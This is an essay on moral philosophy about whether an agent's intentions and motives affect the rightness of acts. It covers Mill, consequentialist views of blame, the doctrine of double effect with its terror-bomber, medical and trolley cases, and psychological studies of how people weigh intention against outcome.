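Mill's footnote about the tyrant defends the claim in the main text of *Utilitarianism* that someone who saves another person from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of being paid. The dutiful rescuer and the one hoping for payment have different motives, but both intend to get the man safely out of the water. The tyrant intends to torture the man he rescues. Mill can therefore approve of the first two rescues and condemn the third while holding that motives do not affect the morality of the act.

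Davies also asked whether betraying a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend is as much a crime as betraying it from the meanest motive. Mill doesn't answer this in the footnote, and his distinction seems to help Davies here. The man wills to save his friend's life, so saving it is part of his intention.

Mill separates intention and motive sharply, which is puzzling because either can influence what happens, and consequences are what a utilitarian cares about. *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy, 2000) discusses several interpretations of the passage. On one interpretation, Mill is explaining how to tell acts apart. In *A System of Logic* he describes an action as a series of two things, an intention to produce an effect and the effect that follows, so a different intention makes a different action. This fits the tyrant well, since Mill describes the rescue as only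 the first step of a more atrocious act. But it does not explain why Mill says that the morality of an action depends *entirely* on the intention, because after using the intention to identify the tyrant's act, we would still have to look at the act's consequences to see whether it was wrong.

Another interpretation starts from the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by law, public opinion or a guilty conscience. Punishment is useful when it discourages people from choosing to do harm. It is less useful against harm they neither wanted nor foresaw, or against motives, which they have little control over. A utilitarian thus has reason to direct punishment at intentions, and if wrongness depends on punishment, it will depend on intentions too. This explains more of the footnote,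 though "entirely" still looks too strong, because the threat of punishment for accidents might make people more careful or persuade them to give up dangerous activities.

Mill cares about motives for a consequentialist reason. A motive matters to our estimate of the agent especially when it indicates a good or bad habitual disposition, because that disposition is likely to lead to further useful or harmful actions. In the drowning case, we might hesitate to rely on the paid rescuer again, since there may be no reward next time.

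### A guilty poisoner and a harmless powder

Suppose a woman stirs powder from a jar labelled arsenic into her husband's tea, intending to kill him, but somebody has replaced the contents with sugar. He drinks the tea and comes to no harm, and nobody else finds out. Psychologists have used similar stories to study how people judge failed attempts.

By the actual-consequences standard, she did nothing wrong if nothing else she could have done would have turned out better. By the expected-value standard, her act was wrong if the probabilities come from her evidence, because the label gave her good reason to think the tea was deadly. But if the label had said sugar and she had convinced herself, for no good reason, that the jar contained poison, her act would not be wrong on that basis. By the intended-consequences standard, her act is wrong in both versions.

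Consequentialists who reject that standard can still take her intention into account by saying, as Moore did of people who do good by accident, that she acted rightly but deserves condemnation. Jonathan Bennett makes a similar division. According to Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Bennett distinguishes a first-order morality of right and wrong acts from a second-order morality of praise and blame for agents, and holds that the agent's attitudes matter only to the second.

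But people normally deserve blame *for* something, as Andrić's argument about the miners suggested, and according to this answer the poisoner has done nothing wrong. Rosebury is also uncomfortable with separating blame from wrongdoing in the opposite case. People usually reserve "you did wrong, but we do not blame you" for someone who was insane or under extreme duress, and it sounds strange when said to a person who took every reasonable step to do good.

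One reply is to imagine a guest who knows that the jar contains sugar. The guest has no reason to knock the cup out of the husband's hand, but has good reason to warn him about his wife. It seems natural, then, to judge what she is doing to him separately from what she is prepared to do. But deciding to kill him was also something she did, and if we judge that decision by its actual consequences, it was no more wrong than stirring the tea. So anyone who defends this view must accept that people can deserve blame without having done anything wrong.

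### Judging a motive by its effects

Consequentialists can also evaluate motives and intentions directly. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, distinguishes several ways of applying the test of utility to motives. We could ask whether a motive is a desire for something useful, whether it leads to useful acts, or, as Bentham suggested, whether it gives rise to good intentions. Motive utilitarians judge a motive by how useful it is to have, counting all its effects, which can give a different answer from judging it by what it aims at. A lover's affection, for example, does more good than a concern for the general welfare would. Pettit quotes the nineteenth-century utilitarian John Austin, who said that no sound utilitarian had ever expected a lover to kiss his mistress "with an eye to a common weal".

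Global consequentialists can apply the same test to the poisoner's intention. Judged by its actual effects, the intention was as harmless as the act, since it led only to a cup of sweet tea. To condemn it, a global consequentialist has to consider something more lasting, such as her hatred of her husband or her willingness to kill. The philosopher Julia Driver defines a virtue as a character trait that *systematically* produces good consequences. On a parallel definition of vice, willingness to kill would be a vice even if it did no harm on this occasion.

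A critic can object that this treats traits more strictly than acts. If we judge a trait by what it usually does, the critic can say, we should also judge putting white powder from a jar marked "arsenic" into someone's tea by what that usually does. A global consequentialist can answer that a trait lasts for years and affects what a person does in many situations, so we judge it by the sum of its effects, whereas an act happens once. This reply is reasonable for a poisoner who is always ruthless. It works less well for one who has been gentle all her life and wanted her husband dead for a single afternoon, because she has no harmful trait to condemn and her intention did no harm.

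### Praise and blame as tools

An agent's intention may be evidence of what she is likely to do next. Bentham divides the wider harm of a crime into alarm and danger. After a robbery, the alarm is the fear of being robbed that other people feel when they hear about it, and the danger is their greater chance of being robbed. How much alarm and danger an act produces depends partly on the agent's state of mind. If a bricklayer is pushed off a house and lands on a passer-by, nobody has any reason to fear the bricklayer afterwards. If a groom rides round a corner at full speed and knocks someone down, people have some reason to fear him, since he may be careless again. They have the most reason to fear someone who does harm deliberately.

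Danger depends on the agent's actual state of mind, whereas alarm depends on what people believe about it. The poisoner causes no alarm, because nobody knows what she did. But she is as dangerous as if the powder had been arsenic, because she may well try again. Her motive also affects how dangerous she is. Bentham would consider her more dangerous if she wanted her husband's money than if she wanted revenge, because the love of wealth is a more constant motive.

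If future conduct is what matters, a consequentialist can choose praise and blame for their effects. Sidgwick wrote that when a utilitarian calls a quality "deserving of praise", this must mean that it is expedient to praise it, to produce more of it in future. Whether a quality deserves praise then depends primarily on how useful the praise is, not on how useful the quality is.

Tomasik applies this idea to choices. A doctor can use a procedure that is certain to cause ten minutes of pain, or one that has a 10 percent chance of causing twenty minutes and otherwise causes none. The expected pain from the second is two minutes, so the doctor chooses it, but the patient is unlucky and suffers for twenty. Tomasik thinks we should still call the choice right, because we want the doctor to make it again. We should scold the rabbit's owner if that would make her more careful, but console her if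 scolding would only depress her and make her less able to look after the rabbit.

On this account we should blame the poisoner about as severely as a successful murderer, because we want to discourage both, and others like them, from trying to kill. But Tomasik gives two reasons for letting the outcome make some difference. First, if two drivers speed through a red light and one of them hits a child, that driver was probably the more reckless. Second, if the law punished only running the light, a driver who had already decided to run it would have less reason to avoid hitting anyone. The second reason also applies to the poisoner. If a failed attempt carried the full penalty for murder, she would have no further penalty to fear for trying again after discovering the sugar.

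If we blame people because of the effects of blaming them, we can end up blaming an innocent person. Tomasik discusses the philosopher Alastair Norcross's example of Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could and has never caused any suffering. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong. Norcross also argues that if one act is wrong, any other act with the same circumstances, intention and consequences must be wrong too, even though punishment might be useful after only one of them. Tomasik answers that if punishment has different effects in the two cases, their circumstances were not exactly the same. He concedes that the example of Agnes is a good objection to defining "wrong" as "useful to punish", but he is not very interested in defining wrongness and wants to know instead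 what it would be best to do.

That reply preserves the policy but does not explain what is wrong with poisoning someone. It also leaves a doubt about a poisoner who is horrified by what she tried to do and would never try it again, since blaming her may seem to achieve nothing. Tomasik can appeal here to the effects of a general norm. He compares the norm against atrocities to a wire that buzzes whenever somebody touches it, and says that incentives work because people have set them up to respond to violations. If we excused every attempt that failed harmlessly and led to remorse, we would weaken the norm for everyone else. But nobody knows about this attempt, so excusing her privately would not weaken the norm. The consequentialist can only add that we are rarely sure that we are in such a case.

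### Malice as part of the outcome

A consequentialist may instead deny that the outcome was harmless, by counting malice as bad in itself. Thomas Hurka, for example, argues that it is good in itself to love what is good and bad in itself to love what is evil. On this view, a world in which a woman tries to kill her husband is worse than one in which she makes him an ordinary cup of tea, even if he is equally healthy in both. If her malicious attempt has a value of −50 and throwing the powder away has a value of 0, the attempt is wrong by its actual results. Bentham could not accept this, because he held that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves.

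Pettit argues for something similar without saying that attitudes are good or bad in themselves. He thinks consequentialists have arbitrarily ignored the consequences an act has because of the agent's attitude. Suppose a colleague helps you move into an apartment. You get the same help whether the colleague is a friend or an opportunist who wants to win your favor. But a friend would have helped even if it had been inconvenient, and you can rely on that. Pettit compares this to an air-conditioning system, which keeps a room at the right temperature and would have done so even if the weather had changed. He counts such reliable help as a further good the friend gives you. In the same way, harm that comes from settled hostility is worse than an isolated harm because it gives people a reason to be wary.

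This has to be stretched a little to cover the poisoner, since she does her husband no harm in the ordinary sense. But he is safe only because somebody switched the contents of a jar. If he learned of it years later, he would probably feel that something bad had happened to him that afternoon. Pettit similarly says that when we discover past hostility, we learn that we had been suffering something bad without knowing it.

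Pettit argues that her malice can be a *consequence* of stirring the tea, even though she already had it when she picked up the jar, because not every consequence is a causal effect. If I promise not to do something and then do it, my act has the consequence of breaking a promise, although the promise came first. Her earlier malice can likewise make stirring the tea an attempt to kill. A simpler argument is that throwing the powder away would have required her to give up her plan, so at least some of the malice would not have existed if she had acted differently.

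Pettit also considers the objection that people cannot choose the attitudes they act from, which was Sidgwick's worry about motives. He replies that they can choose which considerations to treat as reasons. Someone who helps a friend can focus on the friend's need rather than on any favor the help might earn. People can also cultivate better dispositions over time, even if they cannot change them immediately. This partly answers Sidgwick, though a person who chooses to focus on a friend's need may still be moved by the thought of the favor.

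A harder problem is how much weight to give malice. Suppose the powder is neither arsenic nor sugar but a medicine, which cures the husband of an unnoticed illness that would have killed him. If his life is worth 1,000 and her malice still counts as −50, stirring in the powder has a total value of 950, far better than throwing it away. Her attempt to murder him is then the right act. We could avoid this by making her malice worse than −1,000, but malice would then matter more than a life, and we would have to let someone die if that were the only way to prevent one equally malicious attempt that was certain to fail. Hurka holds that an attitude always has less value or disvalue than its object, so he would not make her malice as bad as the death she wanted. A consequentialist who agrees can say that her malice was bad but that saving her husband's life outweighed it.

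## Double effect: harm intended and harm foreseen

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person's intention can make an act wrong even if the person bears no malice. Causing a death as a means to a good end can be wrong even if the person deeply regrets it and the good is much greater than the harm. The act might have been permissible if the same death had been a side effect. In the strictest versions, no result can outweigh the intention to kill an innocent person.

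### Aquinas and the four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who asks in the *Summa Theologica* whether someone may kill an attacker in self-defense. Augustine had said no, because he thought private self-defense always comes from excessive self-love. Aquinas answers that "nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended". A blow may save the defender's life and also kill the attacker. If the defender intends only to save his own life, the blow is lawful, because it is natural for everything to preserve itself. It becomes unlawful if he uses more violence than he needs. Aquinas allows only people with public authority, acting for the public good, to intend the attacker's death.

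This might seem to let people justify almost anything by describing it in terms of a good overall aim. In *Choice, Causality, and Relation*, Porter (2015) argues that Aquinas has a different and more persuasive account of how a person's choice of act relates to their overall intention.

Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if four things are true:

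1. The act in itself is good or at least morally indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Examples from earlier sections show what each condition excludes. Sidgwick's man who commits perjury to save a parent fails the first condition if perjury is wrong in itself, even if it harms nobody. Sir Walter Tyrrel fails the second if he shoots the king out of hatred. He fails the third if he shoots the king to rob the body, even if he regrets the death and means to give the money to the poor. The third condition overlaps with the second, since anyone who chooses a harm as a means also intends it, but it makes clear that a good ultimate aim is not enough.

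The man who pumps poisoned water into the cistern meets the first three conditions. Pumping water is not wrong in itself, he intends only to fill the cistern and earn his wage, and the poisoning helps with neither. He fails the fourth condition because a day's wage is not a serious enough reason to let a household die. Double effect therefore gives grounds for condemning him, which the intended-consequences standard did not.

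Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine never permit killing innocent people as a means. A secular version can be weaker and require only a stronger justification for causing harm as a means than for causing it as a side effect. For example, someone might think that saving five people can justify causing one death as a side effect, but that only saving a thousand could justify causing it as a means.

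### The two bombers

Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* recounts the history behind the doctrine's standard illustration. In June 1940, British pilots had orders to identify and aim at particular targets, and the authorities forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, Bomber Command had instructions to aim at the center of a city. The Royal Air Force later wrote in an official publication of carrying "terror and devastation" to the core of a warring nation.

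McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two pilots who outwardly behave the same way. Each is fighting in a just war and bombs a military facility next to a children's hospital. The explosion destroys both buildings, kills the children and leads to victory. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility to give his side a decisive military advantage, and he knows that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children's deaths to frighten the enemy government into surrendering, and he attacks the facility only because this is the best way to create an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital.

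Supporters of the doctrine usually assume that bombing a military facility in a just war is not wrong in itself, so both pilots meet the first condition. The tactical bomber also meets the second and third. He intends to destroy the facility but doesn't intend the deaths, and they are not his means of winning, because his plan would work just as well if the hospital were empty. The terror bomber fails both. His plan depends on the deaths, so he intends them as a means to victory, however much he hates the thought of them. On the absolute version of the doctrine, his raid is wrong whatever it achieves.

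The tactical bomber still has to meet the fourth condition. If the raid will kill fifty children but destroying the facility will save thousands of lives by shortening the war, he may meet it. But if the raid will only delay the enemy for an afternoon, it is also wrong.

The two pilots differ only in what they intend. The expected-value standard cannot distinguish between them, because their raids have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities. A standard based on foreseen consequences cannot do so either, because both pilots know that the children will die.

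### An unintended harm still needs a justification

The doctrine excuses an unintended harm only if the agent has a good enough reason for causing it, though people sometimes take it to excuse any unintended harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may aim only to relieve the pain, but that is not nearly a good enough reason to kill the patient.

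Even a proportionate harm may be wrong if the agent could have avoided it. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* lists as one of its conditions that agents who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. Other writers add a fifth condition, that agents must try to minimize the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that they must also be willing to accept more risk themselves or give up some of the benefit. For instance, the tactical bomber might have to fly lower to aim more accurately, even though the enemy could then shoot him down more easily.

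The customary law of war has similar requirements. It prohibits attacks that target civilians and requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to spare them. Forces must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also move civilians under their control away from military objectives as far as feasible. The encyclopedia points out that philosophers who call the tactical bomber's raid permissible never mention a duty to warn or move anyone. A pilot could therefore meet all four of Mangan's conditions and still do wrong by attacking without warning.

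The doctrine does not rest on a general rule against intending harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends to remove the leg, and a dentist may deliberately probe a tooth until it hurts. Both can be right to cause the harm, even if they regret it.

### A hysterectomy and a dose of morphine

The doctrine has greatly influenced medical ethics. Suppose a pregnant woman has cancer of the womb. A surgeon who thinks abortion is wrong even to save the mother's life can consistently agree to remove the womb, because the fetus's death plays no part in treating the cancer. On the traditional view, however, a doctor who performs an abortion to save the mother's life intends the fetus's death as a means.

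In the other familiar medical example, two doctors each give a dying patient the same large dose of morphine. One wants to end the patient's suffering by hastening death. The other wants only to relieve the pain but expects the dose to hasten death. Under the doctrine, the first doctor acts wrongly and the second may act permissibly.

This example has misled many people about what opioids do. When doctors adjust the dose carefully to the patient's needs, opioids do not generally hasten death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sykes and Thorns's 2003 review of a large number of studies, which supports this conclusion. It also quotes Susan Anderson Fohr, who found in 1998 that specialists broadly agreed that opioids rarely depress breathing when used appropriately. Doctors, patients and families who believe the myth may leave pain undertreated. Ordinary palliative care, then, does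 not usually hasten death, so doctors do not usually need the doctrine to justify it.

If a treatment really would shorten life, the patient's wishes matter more than the example suggests, yet none of Mangan's conditions mentions consent. An earlier death may be a benefit to a patient who wants to die sooner, in which case the doctrine may not apply, because it covers only harms. If the patient wants more time, perhaps to see relatives, compassion does not justify the doctor in overriding that wish.

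Terminal sedation is harder to fit into the doctrine. Doctors keep a dying patient unconscious because nothing else will relieve the pain, and they do not supply food or water artificially. Chief Justice William Rehnquist appealed to double effect to defend this practice in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock objected that doctors withhold life-prolonging treatment from these patients with the intention of hastening death. If so, a consistent supporter of the doctrine would have to condemn a practice that the law and the medical profession usually accept.

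### Could the terror bomber intend only that his victims seem dead?

All these verdicts depend on knowing what a person intends. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, suggests asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to carry out his raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. In his version, the terror bomber wants to lower the enemy's morale, and the tactical bomber is attacking a factory that it is certain nobody can destroy without killing civilians. Their answers depend on which of their other beliefs we imagine changing along with this one.

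| What else the bomber believes differently | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | goes ahead | goes ahead |
| Everything he would infer from there being no deaths | cancels | cancels |
| Only what he thinks would result from there being no deaths | cancels | goes ahead |

In the second row, the tactical bomber cancels because he infers that the factory must have survived. In the third row, he still expects to destroy the factory, because its destruction does not result from the deaths. The terror bomber no longer expects to lower morale, because the drop in morale does result from the deaths. Bennett thinks this third version of the question correctly identifies what each man intends.

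He does not see why the difference should matter morally. Each bomber would rather kill the civilians than give up his raid, but would avoid killing them if he could still achieve his goal. Each will also be glad to hear that many civilians have died, the tactical bomber because it shows that the bombs probably hit the factory. A supporter of the doctrine can reply that the terror bomber seeks the deaths as well as causing them. According to *Intention, Character, and Double Effect*, an agent seeks the effects he intends but merely causes the side effects he foresees.

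Bennett's test also has the surprising implication that the terror bomber, strictly speaking, intends only that the civilians seem dead, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. To lower morale, he needs their bodies to be out of action long enough for the enemy to believe they are dead, and he needs that belief to last long enough to speed the end of the war. If they all came back to life a year later, his plan would still have worked perfectly. He knows he has no hope of making them seem dead without killing them, but this does not distinguish him from the tactical bomber, who is just as certain that he will kill people.

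Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. *The Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as the difficulty of separating closely related parts of an action to distinguish what the agent intends from what the agent merely foresees. It also arises in a traditional medical case in which a surgeon can save a woman in labor only by crushing the head of the unborn child. Many Catholic moralists have condemned this operation but permitted the hysterectomy. Yet the surgeon may need only to change the shape of the head, in which case he would not mind if the child survived. Bennett concludes that a ban on *intentional* killing condemns neither operation, and a ban on all killing condemns both.

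Philippa Foot suggested that these moralists might say the child's death is "too close" to the crushing of its head for the surgeon to intend only the crushing. Bennett objects that nobody has explained what closeness is or why it should matter. Charles Fried argued that to crush a person or blow him to pieces just is to harm him, so nobody can intend one without the other. Bennett answers that a man can intend to pull a trigger without intending to kill his wife, even if pulling the trigger and killing her were the same act.

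A broader definition of "intended" creates a different problem, because the doctrine might then condemn the kind of self-defense that Aquinas wanted to permit. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person who can stop a potentially lethal attack only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas would say that the defender can intend to incapacitate the attacker without intending to kill him. But if the terror bomber intends to kill the civilians in order to make them appear dead, perhaps the defender intends to kill the attacker in order to incapacitate him. We also cannot safely rely on what people ordinarily call intentional, since experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that moral disapproval influences their answers.

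### Quinn on using the victims

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) distinguishes direct from indirect agency. Agency is direct when an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve the agent's purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. It is indirect when the agent intends nothing for the victims, or when what the agent intends for them does not contribute to their harm. This lets Quinn avoid the question of whether the terror bomber intends the deaths themselves.

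The terror bomber is a direct agent even if he needs the civilians only to seem dead. He intends the explosion to strike them because this serves his purpose, and it kills them. The tactical bomber has no use for the civilians and could still carry out his plan if they lived elsewhere. The surgeon who crushes the child's head is also a direct agent, because he deliberately does something to the child that kills it.

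Quinn's defense of the distinction is loosely Kantian. He thinks direct agency involves an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. In his view, direct agency therefore needs a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but it is not always wrong, so his version gives up the absolute prohibition.

It also makes some traditional examples harder to explain. Defenders of double effect have said that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan points out that if another soldier pushed him onto it, we would say the other soldier intended the harm as a means of saving the group. It seems we should say the same when he jumps. On Quinn's account, the soldier who jumps directly involves himself in something that kills him, and a person who uses lethal force in self-defense directly involves the attacker in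 the same way.

Dangerous rescues raise the same difficulty. A parent throws a child out of a burning building, or a surgeon attempts a risky operation on someone who would otherwise die. If the fall or the operation is fatal, the death results from something the rescuer deliberately did to the victim. These acts may still be permissible. The child would have burned to death anyway, the patient may have consented, the soldier risked his own life, and the attacker posed a threat. These explanations are reasonable, but none depends on the difference between direct and indirect agency. A supporter of Quinn can accept this and apply the doctrine to fewer cases.

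### The trolley and the loop

Philosophers often use trolley cases to test whether double effect explains our moral judgments. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, but a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a second case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley so that his body stops it. Many people think that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is wrong. The doctrine seems to explain this difference, because the death on the side track is a side effect of turning the trolley, while the collision with the large man is the means of stopping it. Quinn's version separates the cases in the same way.

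Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a difficulty by changing the side track so that it loops back to the five. If turned, the trolley will now kill them from the other direction unless it hits the one person and stops, so hitting him becomes the means of saving them. Thomson still thinks turning the trolley is permissible, because a little extra track cannot make a major moral difference.

McMahan does not share her intuition. He imagines that after turning the trolley onto the loop, the bystander discovers that she can free the person before the trolley reaches him. On the original side track, she would clearly have to free him. But on the loop she needs his body to stop the trolley, so freeing him means letting the five die. McMahan thinks she must free him anyway. If McMahan is right, it is hard to see how she could have been allowed to send the trolley toward the person.

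Di Nucci tries to bring the two bombers closer to the trolley cases by placing the munitions underneath a school. The tactical bomber's bombs must now go through the school before they reach the munitions, just as the trolley must hit the large man before it stops. Di Nucci argues that the doctrine gives different answers to cases with the same structure. But the large man's body stops the trolley, while the children do nothing to help the bombs reach the munitions. The tactical bomber would do just as well if the school were empty, so the children's deaths are not a means to destroying the munitions, even though they come first.

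Not all defenders of double effect agree that one may turn the trolley onto the original side track. Elizabeth Anscombe denied that the doctrine permits this, and Thomson later decided that a bystander should not turn the trolley. The trolley cases are therefore weaker evidence for the doctrine than they first seem.

### An adviser who need not ask

McMahan wrote in 2009 that, until about forty years earlier, most moral philosophers thought that intentions can affect whether an act is permissible. He thought that supporters of double effect had since probably become a minority. Some of the most influential opposition came from Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, neither of whom argues from consequentialism.

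Thomson imagines a pilot who asks for advice about whether he may bomb the facility next to the hospital. She thinks it would be a "queer performance" to answer that this depends on which result he would be aiming at. He should not decide whether to drop the bombs by looking inward. The argument behind her example is roughly this:

1. Whether the pilot may drop the bombs depends on the balance of reasons for and against dropping them.
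2. Those reasons are facts about the world, such as the military value of the facility and the number of children nearby, and they do not depend on the pilot's state of mind.
3. So whether he may drop the bombs does not depend on what he intends.

On this view, an adviser who knows the facts need not ask what the pilot intends. The pilot's intention can still matter to how we judge him. For Scanlon, it can show what is morally faulty in how he decided what to do.

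McMahan replies that most people in history have not found it strange to think a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. They do not expect anyone to learn what is permissible by introspection. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention to examine until he has worked out whether he may bomb. But the terror bomber already has a plan, and he can ask whether he may drop the bombs to kill the children. Everyone in the dispute agrees that this goal does not justify killing them. An adviser could tell him that he may attack the facility for its military value but may not carry out his plan of terror. That answer would not be strange, although it does not by itself show that the second premise is false.

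Quinn denies the second premise, claiming that people have stronger rights against intended harms than against foreseen ones. Frances Kamm objects that the children have no right to have the pilot bomb only for a good reason. If the tactical bomber may kill them, they cannot complain if he does so for a different reason.

McMahan answers with a case about killing and letting die. Someone is about to be murdered, and you could save him only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. That injury is serious enough that you may let him die. But you realize that his organs could save several other people and that the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the victim in the head first, breaking your bones anyway. Since you were not going to save him, the murderer would have killed him at the same time, and it is hard to say how your killing him makes things worse for him.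 Yet killing him seems impermissible. Kamm and Thomson accept that killing can be worse than letting die, so they cannot dismiss intention merely because it is a fact about the agent that makes no difference to the victim. This reply does not work against a consequentialist who thinks that killing him is permissible.

Scanlon also argues that we can ask whether something is permissible only if the agent can choose whether to do it. People cannot choose what to see as a reason, so the question does not apply to the reasons for which they act. In his example, a woman saves a man she hates to keep her political opponent from inheriting his money and spending it on campaigning. She cannot follow advice to save him for a better reason if she cannot see one. If saving him for that reason were wrong, she would have to let him die.

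McMahan thinks this example is too easy. Hoping to limit an opponent's campaign funds is not admirable, but it is not wrongful, and defenders of double effect object only to wrongful intentions. He also thinks Scanlon's principle has an unacceptable result. He describes someone who could easily save a life but does not care about the victim and would gain nothing from helping. If this person cannot see the victim's need as a reason, then by Scanlon's principle he cannot choose to help, so letting the victim die would seem to be permissible. McMahan says we should instead criticize him for not deliberating properly, because deliberation could have led him to see the reason.

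### When everyone else should hope for a wrong act

Thomson's case of Alfred resembles that of the poisoner whose powder turns out to be a medicine. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is surely permissible for him to give it to her.

McMahan agrees that Alfred may give his wife what he wrongly believes is poison, but not that he may do so in order to kill her. However, Alfred has no good reason to give it to her as long as he believes it is poison. McMahan thinks this problem is about false beliefs, not intentions, since it would also arise if Alfred loved his wife. What is permissible given the facts may not be permissible given what Alfred believes, so Thomson's question has no single answer.

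Suppose the medicine is so rare and expensive that nobody can require Alfred to give it up. McMahan says we should then *encourage* him to give it to her, even though he would be acting wrongly. For similar reasons, a commander with only two pilots may send a skilled terror bomber to destroy an important military target if the other pilot, who has better intentions, would probably miss it. McMahan even thinks we should prevent 101 accidental deaths rather than 100 murders, assuming that the murderers will do no further harm.

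These judgments are plausible, but they give intention a very limited role. The terror bomber's intention makes it wrong for him to fly the mission, but it hardly affects whether his commander should send him.

Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions never affect permissibility *fundamentally*. They can still be signs of something else that matters, as a vicious character can be a sign of future harm. But he rejects the main arguments for Thomson and Scanlon's conclusion, including that it is odd to consult one's intentions, that people cannot choose their intentions, and that outsiders have little reason to interfere. In reply to the second, for example, he argues that people can choose to act for a particular reason. He also denies that believers in double effect must be confusing judgments about acts with judgments about agents.

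Markoč thinks the best evidence against the relevance of intentions is that attempts to explain why they would make an act wrong have failed. He examines arguments based on cases, on principles such as double effect, and on theories about respect, character and using people as means. His argument puts the burden of proof on defenders of double effect, and the closeness problem shows how hard that burden is to meet. But the strength of his argument depends on how thorough the search for explanations has been, and somebody may yet find a better one.

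### Equal results, equal verdicts?

Consequentialists also object to the doctrine because the two bombers drop the same bombs, kill the same children and win the same war. If only consequences can make acts right or wrong, both raids are right or both are wrong.

Some consequentialists also argue from responsibility. Helga Kuhse, for example, says that the distinction between means and side effects is immaterial because what matters is that the agent freely chose a state of affairs that includes the harm. Sidgwick gives a similar reason for counting foreseen harms as intended. If the two bombers are equally responsible for the deaths, it may seem to follow that their acts are morally equal.

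Oakley and Cocking argue in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* that even if people are as responsible for foreseen harm as for intended harm, the acts may still differ morally. A person can be fully responsible for both a lie and a murder, for example, without the two being equally bad. In the same way, the tactical bomber may be as responsible for the children's deaths as the terror bomber is, and yet have a better justification. A consequentialist can insist that no justification is better unless the results are better, but supporters of double effect deny this.

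Oakley and Cocking also criticize consequentialists who say that intention matters to how we judge agents but not acts. They argue that this position is inconsistent and cuts important conceptual connections between the two kinds of judgment. It is odd to think worse of the terror bomber for his intention while insisting that acting on it was no worse. A consequentialist can restore some of the connection by treating the intention as evidence of what the bomber would do in other circumstances.

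If the enemy moves the children to another building before the raid, the tactical bomber will still attack the munitions plant and the children will live, but the terror bomber will look for them. Di Nucci reports that the philosopher Michael Bratman identifies three ways in which the terror bomber's intention guides him, none of which applies to the tactical bomber. It leads him to work out how to kill the children, including when to attack and which bombs to use. It stops him from ordering a troop movement if this would make the enemy evacuate them. And if he learns in midair that they have moved to a different school, he will try to take his bombs there.

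These differences can matter to a consequentialist because they can change the expected number of deaths. Suppose there are fifty children and a 40 percent chance that the enemy will move them, in which case the terror bomber is certain to find them. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 50, or 30, if the tactical bomber flies, but 50 if the terror bomber does. If the raids are otherwise equally useful, a commander should send the tactical bomber. An air force would also have good reason to train its pilots to aim at factories and not at children.

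But this does not make the two original raids morally different. In those raids the children were certain to be there, and Bennett points out that the doctrine is supposed to apply even when there is no uncertainty. The consequentialist can therefore prefer one pilot or military policy without judging either raid better than the other.

Di Nucci doubts that the pilots' intentions reveal even this much about them. If both pilots think that destroying munitions and killing children would be equally effective, the terror bomber has chosen the worse aim for no good reason, and we don't need the doctrine to explain why that is a serious moral failing. But if the tactical bomber aims at munitions only because he thinks that killing children would not work, he might have chosen terror bombing if he had thought it would. Bratman also accepts that the tactical bomber might choose terror bombing if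 it were his only option. Imagining the children evacuated helps us see what each pilot would do while following his present plan. To judge the tactical bomber himself, we would also need to know what he would do if the munitions plant had already burned down.

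## How people weigh intention and outcome

Philosophers who write about bombers and trolleys often appeal to what most people would think. Psychologists have studied this directly, usually with short stories in which the intention and the outcome can each be good or bad. The woman who stirs powder into her husband's tea can illustrate all four combinations.

| | He is unharmed | He dies |
|---|---|---|
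| She wants to sweeten his tea | ordinary kindness | harmful accident (somebody has filled the sugar jar with arsenic) |
| She wants to kill him | failed attempt (somebody has filled the arsenic jar with sugar) | murder |

An act is easy to judge when its intention and outcome agree, as in a successful kindness or a murder. Failed attempts to do harm and harmful accidents are hard to judge because intention and outcome conflict. Someone who looks only at intentions will condemn the attempt and excuse the accident, and someone who looks only at outcomes will do the reverse.

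People might also use an averaging rule, which scores an act as *w* times the value of what the agent intended plus (1 − *w*) times the value of what happened, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a pleasant cup of tea is worth 1 and a death is worth −1. The failed attempt then scores 1 − 2*w* and the accident scores 2*w* − 1, so the attempt is worse whenever *w* is more than one half. If people judge this way, we can learn whether they give more weight to intention or outcome by asking which of the two hard cases is worse.

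### Children and the wording of the question

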